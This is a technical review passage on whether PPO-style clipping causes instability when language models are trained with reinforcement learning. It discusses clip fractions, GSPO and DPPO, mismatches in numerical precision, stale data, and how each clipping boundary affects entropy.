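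The main evidence that clipping rarely matters in RLHF with a learned reward model comes from Ahmadian and colleagues. They trained Pythia-6.9B on two human preference datasets: TL;DR Summarize, with 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with 112,000 comparisons. They also trained Llama-7B on the dialogues.

In all three combinations, PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average. The researchers then trained Llama-7B on the dialogues with and without clipping. For the runs without it, they also turned off the separate clipping in the value function. They found no meaningful difference in the reward curves. They then removed the ratio too, which left the plain policy gradient. They reported that removing clipping helped slightly, if anything, and took these results as support for their view that large off-policy updates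 are rare in RLHF.

Results from the finished models agree with this, but they are weaker evidence. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from the plain policy gradient beat the human-written references 70.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO. On the dialogues with Llama-7B, the figures were 52.3% and 32.0%. Clipping is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two methods also differed in other ways, and the PPO model's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the policy gradient model.

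Several features of these runs kept the policy close to the one that generated its data. The learning rate was one millionth, a KL penalty kept the policy near the reference model, and the trainer took only two gradient steps per batch. The first step can't clip on fresh data, so an average clipping rate just under 5% across both steps could mean nearly 10% on the second.

Reasoning runs now often take more steps per batch, use no KL penalty, and train on much longer answers. The number of steps is probably not the main difference, because Zhang and colleagues also took two updates per batch in one set of Countdown runs, and GRPO without clipping became severely unstable. The ratio is also used to reweight old samples, and removing that reweighting had almost no effect on stability.

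The KL penalty is a better candidate for what keeps training stable. Zhang and colleagues trained without one by default. When they tried an objective with neither the probability ratio nor clipping, much like Ahmadian and colleagues' plain policy gradient, training collapsed unless they added a sufficiently strong KL penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, was an exception. It stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps they ran it, which they attributed to its smaller updates.

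Clipping can also become more frequent during an RLHF run. When Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model, the clip fraction under the ordinary clipped objective rose during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak or absent.

### How small is a small clip fraction?

Later measurements make 5% look high.

| Runs | Steps per batch | Clip fraction |
|---|---|---|
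| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLHF | 2 | under 5% |
| Li and colleagues, low learning rate | 8 | under 0.02% |
| Li and colleagues, higher learning rates | 8 | about 0.1% |

The first figure is an upper limit and measures how often PPO clipped the loss, so the true gap may be smaller. The table still shows that the clip fraction doesn't reliably indicate whether a run needs clipping, because Li and colleagues' runs at higher learning rates badly needed it.

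Without clipping, the runs with batches of 512 and 4,096 both failed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses. With clipping, the smaller-batch run lasted about twice as long, and the larger-batch run did not fail within the budget of 98,304 responses. The researchers then doubled the larger-batch run's learning rate until it failed even with clipping, but clipping still made it last four times as long. They had switched off the usual cap on the gradient's norm, which might have made clipping look more necessary than it is, but a control run with the cap failed at about the same point as the uncapped ones.

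Other tests gave similar results. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a model with about a billion parameters that took 32 consecutive training steps on each batch of answers to grade-school math problems. Each method below had two runs. Training on fresh data gave 52.6% accuracy.

| How the run handled old data | Accuracy, run 1 | Accuracy, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio with clipping at ε = 0.2 | 53.8% | 52.1% |
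| Ratio without clipping | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| No ratio and no clipping | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Taking 32 steps on the same batch did no measurable harm with clipping. The unclipped probability ratio didn't help and may have hurt training, since it most amplifies the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have risen the most.

Loosening the clipping limit can also hurt training. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) reports that raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 in a GRPO run on stale data led to larger gradient spikes and a temporary drop in training accuracy. This is a single comparison at a high learning rate, so it is weak evidence on its own.

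None of these experiments compares a hard limit with a smooth one, but they do show that clipping can prevent a run from failing even when it affects only one token in a thousand.

### GSPO clips far more and trains better

If clipping itself destabilized training, an algorithm that clips much more should be less stable. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, provide a striking counterexample in GSPO, which clips whole responses according to the ratio

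s = ( π(response) under the current policy ÷ π(response) under the old policy )^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. The exponent averages over the tokens, which keeps s on the same scale for short and long responses.

Averaging over a long response keeps s very close to 1, so the boundaries must be too. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for their GRPO runs. If one token in a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage becomes 1.5 times as likely and the rest don't change, s is 1.5^(1/1000), or about 1.000405. That is just above the upper boundary, so GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens, while GRPO drops only the one that changed. If every token instead becomes 0.05% more likely, s is 1.0005, and GSPO again drops the whole response while GRPO drops nothing.

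GSPO's clip fraction was about a hundred times GRPO's, and changing the clipping ranges did not close the gap. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) also found that GSPO clipped more than GRPO throughout training. Yet in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO trained stably and reached better accuracy than GRPO for the same computation. GRPO converged on their mixture-of-experts model only when they stored the old policy's choice of experts and forced the current policy to reuse it.

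Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level ratios are too noisy to be useful, and they suspect that clipping amplifies the noise, though none of their experiments isolates that effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains GSPO's success more simply, by crediting the clipping itself. A version of GSPO that clipped but didn't multiply gradients by s learned at almost the same rate as one that did both.

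Within a single algorithm, more clipping tends to accompany more instability, as *BAPO* and Çağatan and colleagues both found. But the extra drift from staleness or reuse could have caused both the clipping and the instability, as it could have in Lee and colleagues' GSPO runs. Across algorithms, the association can reverse. A rising clip fraction is a useful warning that the policy is drifting, but it is only weak evidence that clipping causes the instability. The comparison between GSPO and GRPO is also limited because the two algorithms differ in the unit they clip as well as in how much they clip. GSPO keeps or drops whole responses, whereas GRPO can keep some of a response's tokens and drop others.

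### A few tokens, much of the gradient

The share of tokens clipped also understates how much clipping affects the gradient. Li and colleagues computed the gradient from saved copies of their model, on identical data, with and without clipping. In the large batch, clipping removed 0.5% of the tokens, but their combined gradient had 50% to 70% of the norm of the unclipped gradient. In the small batch, clipping removed 0.05% of the tokens, and their combined gradient had 10% to 20% of the unclipped norm.

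This is possible because most gradients in a batch largely cancel. Suppose that 9,950 tokens each contribute a gradient of length 1 in a random direction. In a space with as many dimensions as a language model has parameters, their sum has a length of only about √9,950, or 100. If another 50 tokens all push in one direction, their sum has a length of 50. Those 50 tokens are 0.5% of the batch, and their gradient is about 45% as long as the total. (Lengths in different directions don't add up like ordinary shares, so the other tokens' gradient is still 89% as long as the total.)

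At one early point in training, the clipped tokens' gradient was up to 1.7 times as long as the full gradient. That can happen only if it partly opposed the gradient from the other tokens, so removing it changes the update's direction as well as its size. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that clipping can rotate the gradient substantially without changing its length. Gradients can therefore nearly cancel in practice, which would let a few tokens crossing the boundary redirect an update. Li and colleagues' runs lasted longer with the clipped tokens' gradients removed, which suggests that at least some of those gradients were harmful, but not which ones.

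At Li and colleagues' lowest learning rate, the gradient from clipped tokens was never more than 14% as long as the total gradient. For the small batch, that rate was one millionth, the same as in Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF runs. Li and colleagues also took four times as many steps per batch. The models and tasks differ, but the matching learning rate helps explain why removing clipping made so little difference in Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 runs.

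## What drives the collapses seen in language-model training?

In most experiments so far, runs with hard clipping lasted longer than runs without it, but some clipped runs also collapsed. Besides clipping, the main suspected causes are the training-inference mismatch and stale data. Researchers can test either one by varying it under the same clipping rule and checking whether the collapse goes away.

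### A test that a stable method should pass

Collapse is hard to diagnose on ordinary training problems, because progress also stops when the remaining problems are too hard for the model. To avoid this, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, selected training problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They had a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters try each problem 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A stable algorithm should be able to bring training accuracy on these problems close to 100%.

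In their 2026 paper on trust regions, Qi and colleagues ran this test on several algorithms, taking four gradient steps on each batch of 512 responses.

| Limit on the policy | Ratio capped at 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Collapsed |
| None | Yes | Collapsed sooner |
| Hard clipping against recomputed probabilities | No | Collapsed |
| Hard clipping against recomputed probabilities | Yes | Collapsed sooner |
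| Hard cutoff on divergence from the generating software's probabilities | No | Nearly 100% accuracy |

Capping the ratio, also called truncating the importance weight, means that a token that has become ten times as likely is weighted by three instead of ten. The cap reduces noise, and the CISPO algorithm uses it without dropping any tokens, but here it made matters worse. Rare tokens have the most volatile ratios, so Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap systematically weakened their gradients. The last row shows their own algorithm, DPPO, which decides whether to drop a token based on how far the probabilities have shifted.

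Hard clipping failed this test because of the probabilities it used. Recomputing the old policy's probabilities with the training software makes every ratio exactly 1 before the first update, even if the software that generated the text gave quite different probabilities.

Suppose the generating software gave a token in a bad response a probability of 0.9, while the training software, with the same parameters, gives it 0.3. If the training software recomputes the old probability, the ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so clipping keeps the gradient and training pushes the token's probability below 0.3. The ratio would be 0.33 if it used the original 0.9 instead, and clipping would remove the token's gradient.

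Qi and colleagues checked this by making a single change to a stable version of DPPO, measuring its divergence from the recomputed probabilities instead. The mismatch grew and performance collapsed. Both versions had a hard cutoff, so its abruptness can't explain the difference.

### Half a percent of the updates

The same team then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. They started with the method that had no limit and dropped a token only if it had a negative advantage and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from its value when the token was generated. This stabilized training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not stabilize it, and neither did measuring the 0.5 drop against recomputed probabilities.

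The successful rule targets updates that never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Training was stable after the team removed them. The reward also became more erratic as their share rose, though that correlation is weaker evidence. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage what the model learned in pretraining, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

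This remedy is itself a hard cutoff. A token keeps its whole gradient if its probability has fallen by 0.49 and loses all of it if the drop is 0.51. The rule also adds no gradient to pull the probability back toward its old value. A run that had collapsed without a cutoff recovered when it got one, which should not have happened if an abrupt cutoff were enough to destabilize training.

Ordinary PPO clipping with a lower boundary of 0.8 would also have dropped all these harmful updates, provided it used the generating software's probabilities. A probability can't start above 1, so a fall of 0.5 or more leaves a token with at most half its old probability. Its ratio is then at most 0.5, which is below the boundary. PPO would have dropped many other tokens too, which may slow learning.

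When a token's probability falls by 0.5 over a few small updates, much of the fall probably comes from the mismatch, since the same threshold failed when the team measured from recomputed probabilities, which leave the mismatch out. The FP16 study offers some support, because it found that the largest gaps between the two programs' probabilities approached 1 before a collapse, meaning that one program assigned a token a probability near 1 and the other assigned it a probability near 0.

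### How one model gets two sets of probabilities

The generating software writes a response one token at a time, while the training software processes the tokens of the finished response in parallel. The two programs do the same mathematics, but they divide up the work differently and add numbers in a different order.

With exact arithmetic, the order of addition wouldn't matter, but computers round their results. Most language models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If a program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

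FP16, an older 16-bit format, spaces its numbers eight times as finely. Both orders then give about 1.0059.

BF16 uses more of its bits for range than FP16 does. It can represent numbers up to about 10³⁸, whereas FP16 stops at about 65,000 and loses precision or rounds to zero when numbers get very small. The wider range makes pretraining easier, which is why BF16 became the standard. People who train with FP16 have to multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divide the gradients by the same factor before updating the model. Common training libraries do this automatically.

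Rounding errors pass through many layers before they affect a token's probability, and then they accumulate over the response. If the training software gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher than the generating software did, its probability for an 8,000-token response would be about 3,000 times as high. Errors of that size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically changing the response's probability by only about 9%. Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch on real responses and found that it grew with length, and that over whole responses it was roughly 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

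The mismatch biases the policy gradient, and it can get worse during training. In the FP16 study, the mismatch grew before every algorithm that eventually collapsed did so, while it stayed bounded in the stable ones. The researchers suspect that some bias in the optimization causes this growth, but they haven't identified the bias.

### Changing the precision but not the loss

On the 1,460-problem test in BF16, ordinary GRPO collapsed after reaching at most 73% training accuracy in one software library and 84% in another. These runs used recomputed probabilities and hard clipping with an upper boundary of 1.28. Weighting each token to correct for the mismatch raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A correction based on the probability of the whole response prevented collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy peaked at 95%.

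The team then switched both generation and training to FP16 without changing the algorithms. Training became much more stable, and the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. A policy gradient that only reweighted responses, without clipping, reached 99%, and GRPO with hard clipping did about as well.

Another comparison isolates the mismatch better. The researchers kept training in BF16 and raised only the precision of the generation software, to 32 bits. The run became fully stable, even though the loss and the clipping boundaries were unchanged. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hard clipping alone caused the collapse. Raising the precision isn't a practical remedy, though, because it made generation take nearly three times as long.

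The gains don't seem to come from a better starting model either. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored about the same on two mathematics benchmarks in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit precision.

The results extend beyond the small test. A 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama family, trained with GRPO, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. A run using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, collapsed after about 600 steps in BF16 but did not collapse in FP16. FP16 also improved the stability of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

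FP16 doesn't remove every source of instability. The team still saw occasional numerical spikes in one library. Its runs also took only four steps per batch, so they didn't test very stale data. Developers may prefer 8-bit formats for speed, which brings the mismatch back.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are more exposed

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding error can change which experts the router selects. If the router scores two candidates for the last slot at 0.301 and 0.300, an error of 0.002 can send the token through different parameters.

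Training updates change the router's choices too. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two effects by splitting the probability ratio into

(training software, old model ÷ generating software, old model) × (training software, current model ÷ training software, old model)

where each entry is the probability of the same token. The first factor measures the mismatch and the second measures staleness. Clipping against recomputed probabilities acts only on the second.

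Both factors need to be close to 1 because token-level algorithms rely on an approximation. The correct ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, but these algorithms in effect replace the product with 1 plus the sum of the tokens' deviations from 1. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If each has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 but the approximation gives 2. Deviations this small are far inside the usual clipping boundaries.

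*PR2* (2026) bounds how much a change in expert routing can shift a token's average gradient. The shift is at most twice the largest gradient under any choice of experts, multiplied by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over those choices. The bound has the same form for any clipping rule. It is only an upper limit, but it suggests that changing the shape of the clipping function would not remove this source of error.

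Routing replay, which GRPO needed in the GSPO experiments, directly addresses changes in expert routing by reusing stored expert choices. R2 replays the choices the old model made in the training software, which reduces the effect of staleness. R3 replays the choices made in the generating software, which also reduces the mismatch between the two systems. The drawback of both is that they train the model with fixed routing, so it is not quite the model people will use afterward.

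Zheng and colleagues tested these methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They generated responses in an 8-bit format and trained in BF16 to make the mismatch large. Each update used 1,024 responses.

| Updates per batch | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correction for the mismatch | Stable, best accuracy |
| 1 | No correction | Rapid collapse, sharp fall in entropy |
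| 2 or 4 | Replay without clipping, or clipping without replay | Early collapse |
| 2 | Clipping with R2 | Better than clipping with R3 |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping with R2 | Did not stay stable |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping with R3 | Better than clipping with R2 |

Clipping did not contribute to the collapse with one update per batch, since every recomputed ratio was 1. R3 reduced the mismatch in that run but did not prevent the collapse. With two or four updates, removing clipping made training collapse sooner, the opposite of what should happen if the clipping boundary were the main cause.

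These results seem to conflict with the small-model test, where clipping against recomputed probabilities failed. Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of clipping successfully with replay, but without replay, training collapsed in their experiments too. R3 makes the two programs use the same experts, which should bring the recomputed probabilities closer to the original ones and make the choice between them matter less for clipping. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has no experts to replay, which would explain most of the disagreement. It would not explain the different results with ratio caps. Zheng and colleagues capped their mismatch correction at 5 and still got stable runs, whereas a cap of 3 hastened collapse in the smaller model.

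### Stale data and the learning rate

Even without a mismatch, the current model moves away from the one that generated the data. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how far it could move by sending new parameters to the generating software after every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using GRPO with its ordinary clipping. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed. The results were identical for both model sizes.

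| Learning rate | Every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Collapse depended on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Further runs with an interval of 32 stayed stable for about 1,400 updates with products up to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. The same clipping rule can therefore accompany a stable run or a collapse, depending on how far the policy moves before the data are refreshed.

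Once a run was past the threshold, only the learning rate affected when it collapsed. Every collapse came when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A short run can therefore look stable because it ends before the collapse. With an interval of 32, lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 160 to update 320, so a run at the lower rate would have looked stable if it had stopped at update 200.

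Song and colleagues explain this with a model in which stale gradients reinforce the direction in which the policy has recently moved. The policy then keeps drifting that way from one batch to the next until its old data are no longer useful. Clipping does little to limit this drift because the ratio returns to 1 whenever new data arrive. However, the explanation depends on assumptions about how long the direction persists, which the experiments don't independently establish.

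The exact thresholds can't be assumed to hold for other runs. Most settings had only one run, and the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lasted twice as long as the Llama models at the same learning rates. Qi and colleagues took eight steps per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a 30-billion-parameter model. That is well past the Llama threshold, but GRPO improved slowly without collapsing.

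Stale data can also lower accuracy without causing a collapse. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, with 1,600 updates in each run. The drop therefore occurs with both token-level clipping (GRPO and DAPO) and response-level clipping (GSPO).

### Where stale updates go wrong

A more extreme experiment shows that clipping can prevent collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes runs in which a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,024 updates on each large set of responses. With the usual boundaries of 0.8 and 1.2, training was stable but leveled off at a low accuracy. With boundaries of 0 and 5, the model learned much faster at first and then collapsed. A ratio can't fall below 0, so the lower boundary of 0 put no limit on how far training could push down tokens with negative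 advantages.

Just before the collapse, the average ratio of those tokens fell sharply. In each bad response, the researchers marked the first token whose ratio had dropped below 0.0001. Removing only the tokens below that threshold didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the marked one did.

A token's ratio doesn't reflect how likely the preceding text is. Once one token has become almost impossible, the current model would hardly ever write the rest of that response. But later tokens can still have ordinary ratios, so GRPO keeps learning from them. These harmful tokens could be well inside the clipping boundaries.

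*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that a limit that treats every token separately can miss drift that builds up along the response. In the paper's bound on the error from using old data, the weight on a policy shift at one token is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token response, a shift at the first token can therefore count about ten times as much as the same shift at token 900. This is a worst-case calculation, but the experiment with removed tokens supports a similar conclusion.

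Both groups propose hard rules as remedies. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* recommends dropping a whole bad response once any token's ratio falls below the threshold. With that rule and the looser boundaries, its method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. Mao and colleagues drop tokens based on their position and the drift accumulated before them.

### Is clipping still partly to blame?

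The best case for clipping as a contributing cause comes from *BAPO*, which links it to the loss of entropy that often accompanies a collapse. The paper derives an approximation for the change in entropy after an update:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π, A · X )

Here η is the learning rate, Cov is the covariance across tokens, and X is 1 for a token that clipping keeps and 0 for one it drops. Raising the probability of tokens that are already likely, or lowering that of unlikely ones, concentrates the policy, which reduces entropy. Raising the probability of unlikely tokens increases entropy.

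Tokens with extreme ratios tend to be improbable. The upper boundary therefore mostly removes the gradients of improbable tokens in good responses, which would have increased entropy. In experiments, raising that boundary improved accuracy and reversed the decline in entropy. Loosening the lower boundary, which let in more improbable tokens from bad responses, reduced accuracy and made entropy fall faster.

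So clipping can help destabilize a run by excluding certain updates. But all these comparisons used hard boundaries, and the difference in outcome came from where the boundaries were set. A gradual limit over the same range of ratios would exclude mostly the same tokens.

Clipping can also fail when it uses the right probabilities. In one of Qi and colleagues' five larger experiments, GRPO collapsed while training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that could already reason at length, even though the ratio it clipped was calculated with probabilities from the software that generated the responses. DPPO, which also uses a hard cutoff, remained stable in the same experiment.

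Hard clipping alone is therefore not enough to cause collapse, since the same rule worked once researchers reduced the mismatch or refreshed the data sooner. The evidence is consistent with clipping being a safeguard that sometimes fails and that can contribute to a loss of entropy when its boundaries exclude the wrong tokens. The jump at the boundary may still add to instability in runs that already have stale data or mismatch. Testing this requires changing how abruptly the gradient weight falls while keeping the clipping limit fixed, which none of these experiments did.

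## Does clipping put its limit in the wrong place?

Some critics accept a hard cutoff but think PPO applies it to the wrong quantity. PPO clips the probability ratio, which measures proportional change, and a rare token can become many times more likely with little effect on what the model writes. Qi and colleagues argue that clipping therefore restricts rare tokens too much, which slows learning, and lets the probabilities of common tokens change too much, which risks instability.

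### Large ratios and small shifts

They illustrate the problem with two tokens.

| Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With clipping boundaries of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO drops the first token from the update if its advantage is positive but keeps the second regardless of its advantage, even though the second token's probability changes by about 19 times as much. In the second case, the chance of the model picking a different token rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5.

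The ratio does have a connection to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A token's current probability is its old probability times r, so its absolute change is the old probability times |r − 1|. Adding these up over the vocabulary gives an average weighted by the old policy:

total variation = ½ · average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy

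PPO in effect estimates this average from a single sample, because it checks |r − 1| only for the token that the old policy drew.

In the three-token example, the ratios were 1.10 for "yes", 1.00 for "no" and 0.75 for "maybe", and the total variation was 0.05. Half of |r − 1| is 0.05 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.125 for "maybe". The policy has changed by the same amount whichever token the old policy drew, but only "maybe" has a ratio far enough from 1 for PPO to drop it.

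The estimates average to the true value over many draws, but rare tokens make them very noisy. When the draw is the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the estimate is 49.5, although total variation cannot exceed 1. If the other tokens shrink in proportion, the estimate in the other 9,999 draws out of 10,000 would be about 0.005, half the true value.

Rounding errors also add noise to the probability ratios. Qi and colleagues compared the generating and training software on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical parameters, and found that the ratios of rare tokens were highly volatile while the shifts in probability stayed small. Clipping can therefore drop a rare token because of a numerical error, before training has changed the token's probability.

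### A cutoff on the shift

Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), keeps PPO's one-sided rule and replaces the quantity it tests. It drops a token when

D > δ and A · (r − 1) > 0

where D is a distance between the old and current next-token distributions and δ is the threshold. The second condition expresses the one-sided rule.

Storing both distributions over the whole vocabulary for every token would take too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO therefore reduces them to two outcomes, the drawn token and everything else. Total variation then becomes the probability shift,

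D = |current probability − old probability| = old probability · |r − 1|

so this version amounts to PPO's test multiplied by the token's old probability. Qi and colleagues set δ at 0.15 or 0.2. They also tried KL divergence over the same two outcomes, with a threshold of 0.05.

The two-outcome version of DPPO, like PPO, can't detect probability moving among the tokens that the old policy didn't draw. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens individually. These held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps, so this version should miss very little. It trained no better than the two-outcome version, which suggests that missing these shifts wasn't a serious problem in practice.

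DPPO's cutoff is as abrupt as PPO's. Yao and colleagues keep the limit on the shift but make it gradual.

The choice of threshold also weakens half of the argument for DPPO. At a threshold of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large runs, DPPO allows the token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80, just as PPO does. A lower clipping boundary of 0.8 lets a token with old probability p fall by up to 0.2p, which is never more than 0.2, so DPPO at this threshold is never stricter than PPO on decreases. On increases, it is stricter than PPO with an upper boundary of 1.27 only for tokens that start between about 0.74 and 0.8.

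Any advantage of that version must then come almost entirely from keeping tokens that PPO would drop. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15, which restrict some common tokens more than PPO does, performed about as well as 0.20 in a separate test. The KL version, which also did well, is also stricter on common tokens and would drop the one that fell to 0.80, since the divergence there is about 0.18. So Qi and colleagues have better evidence that clipping restricts rare tokens too much than that it lets common ones change too much.

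### Results on mathematics

The main comparison used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five setups, four based on 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models and one on an 8-billion-parameter dense model. The baselines were GRPO, with boundaries of 0.8 and 1.27, and CISPO, which caps the ratio but drops no tokens. All the methods took their old probabilities from the generating software, so that choice can't explain the differences between them. The test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year.

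DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five setups, including the one in which GRPO collapsed. CISPO collapsed suddenly on the 30-billion-parameter base model and declined or fluctuated in two other setups. On that base model, DPPO without routing replay beat both baselines with routing replay.

Mao and colleagues later ran the same three algorithms as baselines for their method, CPPO, which adjusts DPPO's threshold according to a token's position and the drift before it. The table shows the best average accuracy, in percent, that each method reached on three years of AIME problems.

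| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

DPPO beat GRPO on every model, by 11 points on the largest. But CISPO, which has no cutoff, beat DPPO on the three smaller models and collapsed on the largest. A limit seems to matter most for stability in the large mixture-of-experts model, while on smaller models dropping useful tokens can do more harm than the limit prevents. Xiangxin Zhou is a lead author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check. The comparison also uses each run's best score, which hides any later decline.

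### Why rare tokens matter

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized the idea that clipping holds rare tokens back. In its first GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse.

If all 16 responses to a prompt make the same mistake, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from them. To discover a better answer, the model would have to try something unlikely.

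The upper clipping boundary slows the rise of unlikely tokens. With a boundary of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before clipping removes its gradient. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to be clipped, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. In the DAPO team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper boundary had an average probability below 20%.

The team's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper boundary to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in one batch. These increases compound. A token that reached its boundary in every batch would go from 1% to 50% in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old limit. The team left the lower boundary at 0.8 because it expected that reducing it would push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero and leave the model with fewer choices.

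Clip-Higher raised the policy's entropy and made its responses more diverse, but its direct effect on accuracy was small. When the team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher accounted for the step from 36% to 38%, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems. Other projects still adopted the higher limit, including *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which reports that it helped retain entropy over prolonged training.

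*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single ratio limit suits both rare and common tokens. Under a boundary of 1.2, a token at 8% can gain only 1.6 percentage points. Letting it gain 40 would require a boundary of about 6, which would not limit the rise of a token at 80% at all. BandPO instead sets a limit on divergence and calculates the highest and lowest ratio that limit permits for each old probability. With a KL limit of 0.1, for example, the token at 8% could rise to about 25%. If total variation is limited to δ, the boundaries are 1 ± δ/(old probability), the same as in the two-outcome version of DPPO. BandPO outperformed both GRPO and Clip-Higher on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

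### Lifting the limit for rare tokens only

To test whether clipping rare tokens is the problem, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and Clip-Higher but removed clipping for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. In the ordinary run, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, so this change affected much of the clipping.

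They then removed only one boundary at a time for these tokens. Removing the upper one kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing the lower one let training lower the probability of rare tokens in bad responses without limit. This made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both gave fast and stable learning.

This complicates DAPO's account, since the lower boundary turned out to matter more for speed.

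A list of the tokens that GRPO clipped most often is weaker evidence, because it doesn't adjust for how often each token occurs. Qi and colleagues found many numbers, mathematical symbols and reasoning words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus" on the list, and concluded that clipping interferes with tokens essential for solving problems. But the list also includes "the" and the comma, so it may partly reflect which tokens are common in mathematical writing.

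### How each boundary changes entropy

The experiments in *BAPO* suggested that the upper boundary lowers entropy and the lower one raises it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that one token has nearly all the probability at most positions in a response. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The tokens whose probability ratio can change a lot are therefore mostly rare alternatives. The upper boundary keeps these from becoming more likely, and the lower one keeps them from disappearing.

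Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each token in each context. The proof depends on one token being dominant. When they trained a model with randomly initialized weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, clipping didn't raise or lower entropy.

They also trained language models on random rewards. Such rewards don't favor any response over another, so to a first approximation any change in entropy should come from clipping. With the usual boundaries of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy fell, so the upper boundary had the stronger effect. The same happened in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also used rewards unrelated to correctness, likewise found that clipping mainly affects entropy.

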